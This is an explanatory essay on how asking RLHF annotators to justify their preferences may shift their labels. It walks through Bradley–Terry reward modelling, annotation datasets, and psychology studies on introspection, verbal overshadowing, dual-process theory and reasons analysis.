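# Asking annotators to justify their preferences: effects on the judgement, and what is lost without reasons

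## How preference labels are collected, and what it means to distort one

Developers of AI chatbots train their models partly on human preferences. An annotator, usually a contractor or crowdworker, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer records each pick as a preference label and uses many thousands of these labels to steer what the model writes. Some developers also ask annotators to write down why they preferred an answer, while others record only the pick.

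Asking annotators to explain their preferences may change those preferences, and people do not always know why they chose as they did. But a preference given without reasons does not show whether the annotator liked the facts, the tone or the length.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model what to do about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. The model produces two answers. Answer A is short and kind and suggests a letter to the landlord. Answer B lists the legal steps in order. An annotator reads both and clicks on A, and the developer stores the request, the two answers and the click.

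From many such records the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a scale:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks more probable. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual pick. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

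The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This saves a lot of human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The reward model covered the rest, so an error in the labels can spread well beyond the comparisons that annotators saw.

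The formula does not use the annotator's written reason. The scores depend on the request and the answers, so the computation is the same whether the annotator wrote that A was kinder, wrote that B was too long, or wrote nothing. Developers can add the strength of a preference to the calculation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did so in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by multiplying the penalty by a number from 1 to 3, but they had to train a separate kind of model to use their annotators' reasons.

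Asking for a reason can still matter, because it may change which response an annotator picks. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators pick A over B without being asked for a reason. A reward model that fits these picks exactly scores A higher than B by ln(73/27), about 0.99. Now suppose that asking for a written reason leads eight of the 73 to pick B instead, because B's list of legal steps is easier to defend in writing than A's kind tone. The gap falls to ln(65/35), about 0.62. If the same thing happens across many comparisons, a chatbot trained on these scores learns to give more lists at the expense of a kind tone.

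Random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues built into their formula a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random. This corrects for errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not for a shift that always favours the more defensible answer.

### Quick picks and written reasons

In the early work, researchers did not ask annotators for reasons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. These quick responses suited the researchers' aim of saving human time. Giving the feedback themselves, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. If they had also spent a minute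 writing a reason for each comparison, the writing alone would have taken fifteen hours.

Although the contractors chose quickly, they worked from written criteria. For one robot, they were to favor movement to the right and use height only to break ties. Before judging Atari games, they had to play each game for five minutes.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked with conversation, where nobody can write down such simple criteria. At each turn a crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, or, in a separate task, the more harmful one. The team largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what these words meant. They thought human feedback has the greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit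 but hard to turn into rules. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal, so the strength ratings did not reach the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues had annotators choose quickly using clear criteria. Bai and colleagues left the criteria open, but that is not the same as hurrying annotators, so it would be wrong to describe both projects as collections of snap judgements.

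Several later datasets ask annotators for reasons, including those of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues and of Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes another, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The annotators chose among four answers and explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Explanations are appealing partly because a training method might learn from them directly. They also help with quality control, since human auditors read them. Wanting to satisfy an auditor may influence an annotator's choice as much as writing the explanation does.

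Developers can ask annotators for reasons in several ways. Free text is the most open, while tags limit the annotator to ticking reasons from a ready-made list. Highlighting ties the reason to particular words in an answer. Rating by criterion requires separate scores on, say, correctness and length, which directs attention to considerations the designers chose in advance. Developers can also combine these forms. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, put checkboxes for each answer (it leaks sensitive information, or it misses relevant information), a five-point preference scale and a box for a free-text explanation on one page.

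The timing of the request also varies. Giving a reason or a set of ratings before the choice can shape the choice directly. When the request appears together with the choice, the annotator may go back and forth between the two. Asking afterwards seems safest, but only if the annotator cannot revise the choice and did not expect the request, and someone who has seen a text box under twenty comparisons will expect one under the next. PrivacyAlign guarded against a different influence by showing an AI-written comparison of the two answers only after the annotator had submitted the labels, the preference and the explanation. Nothing similar separates the preference from the explanation, which the annotator fills in before saving. PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 annotators, generally asked for comments at the end of a conversation. This separates the comments further from the choices, but makes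 it harder to tell which choice a comment explains.

The worry about timing rests on a distinction in psychology between intuitive judgement and deliberation. An intuitive judgement comes quickly and without explicit steps, as when a reader finds a reply cold before they can point to the sentence that made it so. Deliberation is slow, explicit reasoning that holds several considerations in mind at once, as when a reader checks each legal step in Answer B against the user's situation. Asking for reasons plausibly moves people towards deliberation, but deliberating and writing reasons don't always go together. An annotator can deliberate for ten minutes and write nothing, or pick in two seconds and type "more detailed".

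### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about written reasons often conflate three claims. One is that asking for a reason changes the label. Researchers can test this without reading the explanations, by asking a random subset of annotators to explain their picks and comparing their labels with those of annotators who weren't asked.

Another claim is that the stated reason misreports what caused the label. Testing this requires independent evidence of the cause. If annotators tend to pick whichever answer appears on the right, the researcher can swap the sides and see the picks change, while the annotators still cite clarity and tone. They can be sincere in giving these explanations. Asking for a reason can also leave the label unchanged, so evidence of misreporting is not evidence that the request changed the label.

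The remaining claim is that a dataset without reasons lacks information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive, and something the user can act on, respectively. When two of them pick the same answer, their labels are identical although they have judged different things. Labels without reasons would lack this information even if asking for reasons were harmless and every reason were accurate.

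The three claims also support different policies. If giving reasons makes labels worse, a developer might collect reasons on a separate sample and not ask for them when collecting the main labels. If annotators' reasons misreport what caused their preferences, the reasons fill the gap in the data less well than they seem to.

### When a changed label is a worse one

Asking annotators for reasons may change their labels without making them worse. The eight annotators who switched to Answer B may have noticed, while writing their reasons, that the kind reply gave poor advice. Judging whether the change is harmful requires a standard, and researchers have used at least four.

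Agreement with experts is the most convenient standard for judging labels. When Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure has no clear meaning until someone decides whose view of "helpful" should count. The standard also risks being circular, because if the experts reached their labels by careful analysis, annotators who analyse will tend to agree with them whether or not analysis leads to better choices.

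Where an answer is right or wrong, accuracy is a firmer standard. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they report that the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. Asking for reasons would improve such labels if it led people to click on the links. But there is no answer key for much of what annotators judge, such as the warmth of a reply.

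Later satisfaction is a suitable standard for judging choices that people live with. If people who explained their choice of a picture like it less a month later than people who just chose, explaining seems to have made their choices worse. Annotators seldom use the answers they pick, so this standard applies to them only indirectly, perhaps through the satisfaction of the users who receive such answers.

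Researchers can check an annotator's consistency without experts or an answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one annotator had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, an annotator rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. These examples show how unstable labels can be before anyone asks for a reason, but they are ratings of single items, so they don't give an error rate for choices between two answers.

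However, annotators can be consistent for the wrong reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look reliable. Asking annotators to justify their preferences could raise consistency in the same way, by leading them to adopt a rule that is easy to state and apply it everywhere.

Ghafouri and colleagues' paper also complicates the word "distort", which suggests that a preference existed before the request for reasons changed it. They draw on decades of research indicating that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. In those cases, asking for reasons is one more influence on a judgement already shaped by the screen, the wording and the order of the answers, so a label given without reasons is not automatically the true one. Researchers can still compare which procedure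 gives labels that are more accurate, more stable or closer to what users want, but neither procedure directly measures a preference that was already formed.

### What annotators are there to supply

Which standard applies depends on why the developer asked annotators for their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. On the evidence model, annotators give the designers new information, either about matters of fact or about what a community believes or prefers. On the authority model, annotators have some right to settle how the system should behave because they represent the wider public.

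Coyne argues that the right way to check labels depends on the annotators' role. Comparing their labels with the designers' own "gold" labels makes sense under extension, where annotators apply the designers' judgement. Agreement among annotators is a good sign under extension and when they give evidence about facts, since both cases have one right answer. It is a poor test when annotators report a community's preferences or exercise authority, because people who represent a divided public ought to disagree.

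Whether the eight switches to Answer B in the deposit example are a distortion depends on the model. If the annotators extend the designers' judgement, the switches are an improvement when the designers would have picked B. If they supply evidence about facts, it depends on whether B states the law correctly. If they supply evidence about what users prefer, and 73% of users prefer A, the move from 73 to 65 is a distortion, even if all eight can defend their new choice well. Under the authority model, the result matters less than how the group reached it. A request for reasons might help its members reach a considered decision. It might also give more influence to people who write easily, if the others settle for whatever choice they can explain.

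Coyne expects most systems to need more than one model, such as evidence for whether a chatbot gives the correct medical dose, mainly extension for its tone, and authority for whether it should take sides in a political controversy. Asking for reasons could therefore improve the labels for one quality and damage those for another in the same dataset. The wording of the request may also change the question that annotators think they are answering. Coyne notes that mentioning company policy tilts them towards extension, while asking what most people would find offensive tilts them towards evidence. *PrivacyAlign* instructs annotators to cite what would feel invasive or unnecessary to the person whose data is at issue. An annotator who had been judging which answer was more useful may then start to judge on that person's behalf.

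## Theories of how giving reasons could change a judgement

Asking annotators for reasons may change their answers by leading them to answer a different question. Psychologists have also proposed ways giving reasons could change a judgement even when the question stays the same. They developed these ideas in studies using stockings, puzzles, faces and gambles, not chatbot answers, and they disagree about when giving reasons affects judgements and whether it makes them better or worse.

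### Reasons as guesses about causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they liked something, they look for a cause that would plausibly make a person like it, and sincerely report that cause as their own. In the paper's example, a guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

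In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson point out that a stocking's knit or weave sounds like a reason for liking it in a way that its place on a table does not.

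In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the rate at which students gave the expected words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs but didn't think of them as a cause. They said instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

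If reasons come from general theories about causes, an outsider who holds the same theories should be able to guess the reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a job application to read and varying five details in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect them. Their guesses closely matched the women's reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. The women's reports also matched the measured effects of the details for ratings of intelligence (0.94), but not for how much they liked the applicant (−0.31) or for her sympathy and flexibility (both close to zero). Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that the culture has clear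 rules about what makes a person seem intelligent and much vaguer ones about liking. But each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it doesn't show whether any individual woman knew what had swayed her.

If this account is right, annotators should give accurate reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, such as a wrong date in one of the answers, and inaccurate reasons when the cause is the order of the answers or their position on the screen. Training in explicit rules should make reasons more accurate. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could partly describe how they weighed different kinds of information, and Nisbett and Wilson thought this was because they remembered the rules they had learned. An annotator with detailed guidelines could likewise give accurate reasons by reciting them. A developer could check for this by asking people who did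 not label a comparison to guess the annotator's reasons. If their guesses are as accurate as the annotator's own reasons, the written reasons contain no special knowledge of what caused the label.

The passers-by had already chosen their stockings when the interviewer asked why, so a mistaken explanation could not change their choice. On this account, asking for reasons would change a label only if annotators revised their choice to fit the reason, or began to choose with a reason in mind.

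Nisbett and Wilson concede that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also concede that, in some of the studies, people may have been right that something else influenced them more than the factor the experimenters varied. That explanation is hard to apply to the stockings, which were identical. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate.

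Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of the findings but disputed what they showed about memory. They argued that many of the questions invited people to theorise, since it was easier to make up a sensible answer than to recall what they had been thinking. People could not answer some questions from memory at all. A person who saw one version of a situation cannot remember why she behaved differently from people who saw another version, because she never made that comparison. Similarly, the effect of position in the stockings study shows up only across many people's choices. Ericsson and Simon also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the difference between the mental "content" people can report and the "process" they cannot.

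### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

Ericsson and Simon's theory starts from short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. People can report what is in it, but not steps that never pass through it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report that 7 times 45 makes 315, but not how they retrieved the fact that 7 times 5 is 35.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first have to translate something, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, they do extra mental work to produce the report, either searching their thoughts for a particular kind of content or working out something they were not attending to, such as a motive. Ericsson and Simon predict that Level 1 leaves thinking unchanged, that Level 2 can slow it down, and that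 only Level 3 changes its course. A later meta-analysis of think-aloud studies tested this last prediction more widely.

In an experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon review, people solved problems by working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, was relevant. Forty people thought aloud and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon expect this pattern when people only have to put what they see into words.

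Having to give reasons can change how well people solve a problem. Gagné and Smith had people practise the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Those who had to state a reason for every move later solved a harder, six-disk version in fewer moves and less time than those who had practised without giving reasons. Wilder and Harvey later found that people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, which suggests that the benefit came from looking for a reason rather than from speaking.

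These results show that giving reasons can improve performance, but the theory predicts only that giving reasons will change how people think. Planning ahead helps people solve the Tower of Hanoi, though it's less obvious that the same kind of effort would help an annotator judge the warmth of a reply.

The theory also predicts little or no effect when people are already attending to the information they have to report. In experiments by Brehmer, people predicted a number from the length of a line, and describing their rule after each prediction did not affect their performance. Ericsson and Simon think these people were probably already using the rule consciously. So an annotator who has checked the legal steps in Answer B one by one should be able to type "B gives the steps in order" without changing their mind, but one who simply found Answer A kinder has to work out where that impression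 came from.

Ericsson and Simon warn that people may change how they approach a task so that they can supply the requested information on later trials. Annotators might do this once they expect a text box asking for their reasons. Writing may also have its own effects. Ericsson and Simon's review mostly covers evidence about speech, but it mentions a study by Silveira in which people produced ideas for a creativity test. Writing the ideas down was associated with more evaluation and censorship than saying them aloud.

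### Attributes that are easy to name

Timothy Wilson's later work, which includes experiments with jams and posters, offers an explanation of how giving reasons could change a choice. When people have to explain a preference, they think of attributes that are plausible and easy to put into words. They then treat these attributes as a fair sample of what they think, and give them more weight than before. In the 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson had already observed that people judge one another partly by posture, gaze and tone of voice, but tend to leave these out of their explanations because they have few words for them.

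Some invented figures show how this could reverse a preference. Suppose that an annotator rates Answer A at 8 for warmth and 5 for completeness, and Answer B at 5 for warmth and 8 for completeness. Without having to give a reason, the annotator puts a weight of 0.6 on warmth and 0.4 on completeness:

A = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8  
B = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2

The annotator picks A. Now suppose that completeness is easier to write about, and that the request for a reason swaps the two weights:

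A = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2  
B = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

The annotator finds A just as warm as before and B just as complete, but now picks B because they give completeness more weight relative to warmth. As with the eight switches in the deposit example, whether this is harmful depends on what the labels are for.

If w is the weight on warmth and 1 − w the weight on completeness, A's lead over B is 6w − 3, so the two answers tie when w is 0.5. A request that lowers the weight on warmth by 0.2 reverses the choice only for annotators who started between 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who started at 0.9 ends at 0.7 and still picks A, but A's lead falls from 2.4 points to 1.2. A dataset that stores only picks would not show this change, while one that also stores preference strength might. If A were better than B on both qualities, no change in the weights could make B win.

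Ericsson and Simon describe one study that seems to show a change of weights. Baranowski had psychologists make two series of clinical judgements from patient profiles, and asked some of them to explain their judgements during the second series. Formulas relating the judgements in one series to the information in the profiles fit the other series less well for the psychologists who explained their judgements than for those who didn't. This suggests that explaining changed how much weight they gave to different pieces of information, but the result doesn't show which pieces they gave more weight or whether their judgements improved. The psychologists who explained their judgements also took two or three times as long, and the extra time may itself have affected the judgements.

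Wilson's account requires researchers to decide in advance which attributes are easy to name, which is difficult. Annotators can type "kinder" as quickly as "more complete", but "kinder" may be harder to back up, since a reader can count the steps in an answer, while its warmth is spread over many small choices of wording. Unless researchers measure ease of naming before they look at the picks, they can explain almost any shift by saying that the winning attribute was easier to express. They would also need to separate ease of naming from accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. An annotator may favour completeness because an auditor can easily check it, rather than because it came to mind more readily. Asking some annotators for private notes that no auditor will read would help to distinguish the two.

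### When a description interferes with an impression

In verbal overshadowing, describing something that is hard to put into words makes people worse at recognising or judging it afterwards. In the original experiment, which many laboratories have since repeated, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some of them then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated word puzzle. Of those who had written a description, 38% picked the robber out from eight faces, compared with 64% of the others.

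Schooler proposed two explanations for why describing a face can make it harder to recognise. The first, recoding interference, is that a witness who has written "thin face, dark eyes" has a verbal record of the robber as well as a visual one. The verbal record is poor, because faces are hard to put into words, and it interferes with the visual one when the witness tries to recognise the robber. The second is a processing shift. Describing a face makes the witness attend to separate features, and the witness is still doing this when recognition requires taking in the face as a whole.

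Interference depends on a memory of the thing described, so it should matter little when the annotator can reread both answers. It could matter more after a long conversation that the annotator has to judge as a whole. A processing shift could affect annotators even when they can reread both answers, because they would start comparing sentences and lose their overall impression. The shift could also carry over to the next comparison, even if no reasons are requested there. An experiment that asks the same annotators for reasons on only some comparisons might then underestimate the effect.

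Expertise may determine whether describing a movement helps or harms memory of it, as Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014) found with 92 adults in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*. Participants watched a fencing sequence, about three seconds long, four times. For the next five minutes, half wrote a description precise enough for someone else to identify the sequence, and the other half did a word puzzle. All then tried to pick out the sequence from four videos. They went through this procedure seven times.

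Describing the sequence raised the share of correct answers from 70% to 90% among people who had never fenced, but lowered it from 93% to 81% among recreational fencers. Experts scored 97% without a description and 96% with one. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues argue that describing something does harm when people can perceive it better than they can talk about it. On their account, this was true of the recreational fencers, while the novices had little skill of either kind and the experts had plenty of both.

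The experts' scores were so close to perfect that the test could hardly have shown an improvement, and each of the six groups had only 15 or 16 people. Recognising a video also has a correct answer, unlike many preferences. Still, many annotators may resemble the recreational fencers when they judge tone. They have read messages all their lives and can tell a cold reply from a kind one, but few have learned to analyse how a writer creates either tone. If this explanation is right, asking for reasons would be more likely to impair their judgement than an experienced editor's.

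### Whether deliberation corrects intuition or disrupts it

Dual-process theories model both intuitive judgement and deliberation, usually called Type 1 and Type 2 processing. In Evans and Stanovich's version, which psychologists call a default-interventionist model, Type 1 processing supplies a quick default response and Type 2 processing sometimes replaces it. In a familiar puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. Checking the sum shows that the bat alone would then cost $1.10, and that the ball must cost 5 cents.

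If a request for reasons prompts this kind of checking, it should improve labels wherever first impressions mislead. An annotator who likes an answer because it sounds confident might notice, while trying to justify the preference, that it gets the law wrong. In Evans and Stanovich's model, however, deliberation isn't always better, because intuition works well in familiar situations where people can rely on cues they have practised many times.

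Practice alone does not make an intuition reliable, though, because a response can become fast and automatic whether or not it is correct. Someone who has advised tenants for years, and has seen which letters got the deposit back, has had a chance to unlearn bad instincts. An annotator who labels thousands of answers without finding out whether the advice worked will get faster but has no way to learn which judgements were wrong. The case for leaving practised intuition alone therefore depends on good feedback. The same annotator may have better intuitions about whether an answer sounds warm than about tenancy law, since people see every day how others react to what they say.

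In *Thinking about thinking*, Mega and Volz (2014) challenge the idea that deliberation corrects faulty intuitions. They argue that people must represent an intuitive response to themselves before they can override it, and that research on verbal overshadowing suggests this step can distort the experience. For example, an eyewitness who describes a robber can lose some of a usable memory by thinking about it carefully. They also cite a study by Wilson and Schooler in which students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain university courses agreed less with experts than students who did not. Mega and Volz propose a "default-disruptive" view, in which deliberation interferes with a good intuitive response when the experience is hard to describe.

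Mega and Volz's short theoretical paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence comes from the same studies that the accounts of verbal overshadowing and attribute weights try to explain. Recognising a face is also a highly practised skill, so Evans and Stanovich could reply that their model already treats it as a case for intuition. But Mega and Volz say the problem extends to situations where previous experience does not supply the answer. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can tell when to stop deliberating. If reflection distorts the impression it is supposed to check, people may override a sound judgement without noticing.

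Other critics doubt that intuition and deliberation need separate mechanisms. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, suggest that deliberation may work partly by causing a delay. The response that comes to mind first is strong at the start and then fades, which gives weaker alternatives time to catch up. They draw on experiments by Simpson and colleagues with children aged three and four, who made fewer impulsive errors after a short wait. The wait helped even when a distraction kept the children from thinking about the task.

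Martiny-Huenger and colleagues tested their idea in three studies with a total of 175 participants. The participants repeatedly chose between a small but certain share of a piece of land and a gamble on a larger share, knowing that some of their choices would earn them money. People gamble more when a choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains, and the researchers treated this habit as the dominant response. Some participants memorised a plan to think carefully before deciding, while others planned to respond spontaneously or made no plan. In all three studies, planning to think carefully reduced the effect of the descriptions. If careful thought had also improved participants' reasoning about the odds, they should have chosen the option with the higher average payoff more often, but there was no noticeable increase.

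The missing effect on payoffs is weak evidence, since a study can fail to detect an effect that exists. One of the three studies also fits the delay explanation poorly. Participants who planned to think carefully and those with no plan both took 8.46 seconds on average, but the first group responded less to how the choice was described. The researchers advise caution about that study.

If the delay explanation is right, annotators may abandon their first choice only because their first impression has faded. With two answers to choose from, they can only switch to the other one, and developers might wrongly take the resulting preference label as a sign that this answer had better arguments behind it. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing annotators who write reasons with annotators who spend the same time on an unrelated task before choosing. If both groups switch equally often,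 the reasons themselves are not responsible.

Martiny-Huenger and colleagues also note that earlier studies of loss and gain descriptions used different methods to encourage more thought, including asking for justifications, and got conflicting results. They suggest that people who have to justify a decision may construct their reasons after making it.

### What the accounts predict

The table applies each account to an annotator who has to give a reason while still free to change the pick.

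| Account | Reasons should hurt when | Reasons should help when | Reasons should do nothing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred causes (Nisbett and Wilson) | the annotator changes the pick to fit a plausible but mistaken reason (an added assumption) | no prediction | the annotator keeps the original pick, even if the reason is wrong |
| Levels of verbalisation (Ericsson and Simon) | working out a reason replaces a better way of judging | working out a reason leads to useful planning or checking | the annotator was already attending to what the reason describes |
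| Attribute weights (Wilson) | qualities that are hard to name deserve the weight they lose | the annotator had given too little weight to qualities that are easy to name | one answer is better on every quality, or leads by a wide margin |
| Recoding interference | the judgement relies on memory of something that words capture badly | no prediction | both answers stay in view |
| Processing shift | the overall impression is the better guide | the details are the better guide | the annotator was already judging detail by detail |
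| Default-interventionist | deliberation overrides an intuition trained by good feedback | the first impression is wrong and the annotator knows enough to correct it | deliberation confirms the first impression |
| Default-disruptive (Mega and Volz) | the preference rests on an experience that resists description | no prediction | the preference does not rest on such an experience |
| Delay (Martiny-Huenger and colleagues) | the first response was the better one | the first response was the worse one | neither answer had a head start |

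## Experiments that ask for reasons before the judgement

Timothy Wilson proposed that giving reasons makes people put more weight on attributes that are easy to name. If so, people who explain a preference before stating it should sometimes choose differently. Wilson and his colleagues tested this with a reasons analysis, in which participants list why they like or dislike something before rating it or choosing. In their best-known experiments, participants believed that nobody would read their lists. Other researchers have studied people who expected to defend their choice to someone else, which is closer to what annotators face when an auditor checks their explanations.

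### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, so the differences in quality were large, at least to experts.

Two psychologists, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, demonstrate the experiment in a teaching video. After tasting the jams, students in the reasons group write down why they like or dislike each one, while the others write about why they chose their college major. The experimenter tells the students that the notes are only meant to organise their thoughts, and throws the notes away. A second experimenter, who does not know which group each student is in, then hands out rating forms, which the students put anonymously into a covered box.

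The students who gave no reasons for liking the jams agreed fairly well with the experts. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel put the average correlation near 0.6, where 1 means that a student's ratings rose and fell exactly with the experts' and 0 means no relation. For the students who gave reasons, they put it below 0.2, too low to distinguish from zero. Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*, a popular account, gives 0.11 and reports that these students preferred the experts' least favourite jam to the experts' favourite.

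Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria. For example, a student might write that a jam is lumpy and then mark it down, although the lumps had not spoiled the taste.

Their second study had 243 students choose college courses. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, describes three groups, all of which read detailed information about nine psychology courses. One group only read it. Another wrote down why they would or would not want to take each course. The third stopped at every piece of information to rate whether it made them more or less likely to take the course. The experts here were students who had already taken and evaluated the courses.

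Students in the second and third groups were less likely to register for the courses with the best evaluations than students who only read the information, but no more likely to register for the worst. The effect was weaker for those who wrote reasons. According to AcaWiki, their course ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who only read the information, so the evidence that writing reasons did harm comes from their registrations.

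Rating every attribute had the larger effect, and Wilson and Schooler explain it differently. They argue that it moderated students' judgements, so that the students saw less difference between courses. Developers do something similar when they ask annotators to score several criteria separately before giving an overall preference.

Some invented figures show how this could flatten a preference. Suppose that an annotator cares mostly about correctness and gives it a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 each for completeness, warmth and brevity. Answer A scores 8 for correctness and 5 for everything else. Answer B scores 5 for correctness and 6 for everything else:

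A = 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × (5 + 5 + 5) = 7.1  
B = 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × (6 + 6 + 6) = 5.3

After scoring the four qualities one by one, the annotator starts to treat them as equally important:

A = 0.25 × (8 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 5.75  
B = 0.25 × (5 + 6 + 6 + 6) = 5.75

A's lead of 1.8 points has disappeared. If these were a reward model's scores, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 86% of annotators pick A with the first set of weights and 50% with the second. A developer looking at the second set of labels might conclude that the annotators were careless or that the two answers were equally good. But if the developer wants all four qualities to count equally, the second set of labels is the right one.

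### Judging a choice by the chooser's later satisfaction

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for judging jam, because someone who likes a jam that experts dislike, and goes on enjoying it, hasn't clearly made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier studies in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They answered it with an experiment in which people chose something to keep and later reported how much they liked it.

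The participants were 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Each sat about three metres from five posters. Two were reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had been popular in a pretest. The other three, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats, were humorous and had been much less popular.

Women in the reasons group had half a page per poster to explain why they liked or disliked it. The control group instead explained why they had chosen their major and their university, and wrote about their career plans. As in the jam study, the experimenter said that she did not need the notes and put them in the bin, although the researchers analysed them later. The women then rated the posters anonymously.

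The experimenter then announced that the study was over, offered each woman a free poster as a surprise, and left the room while the woman chose. The posters were rolled up with the blank side out, so the experimenter could not see which one was gone when she returned. These precautions make it unlikely that the women chose a poster because it was easy to defend to someone else.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 and the share of each group that took each poster.

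| Poster | Rating, control group | Rating, reasons group | Chosen by control group | Chosen by reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

The control group rated the art posters about 3.2 points higher on average than the humorous ones, while the reasons group rated them about 0.6 points higher. Twenty of the 21 women in the control group (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%). The Monet was the favourite in both groups.

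An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, phoned the women and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer. She also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. Wilson and colleagues combined the answers into a standardised score with an average of zero. The control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26.

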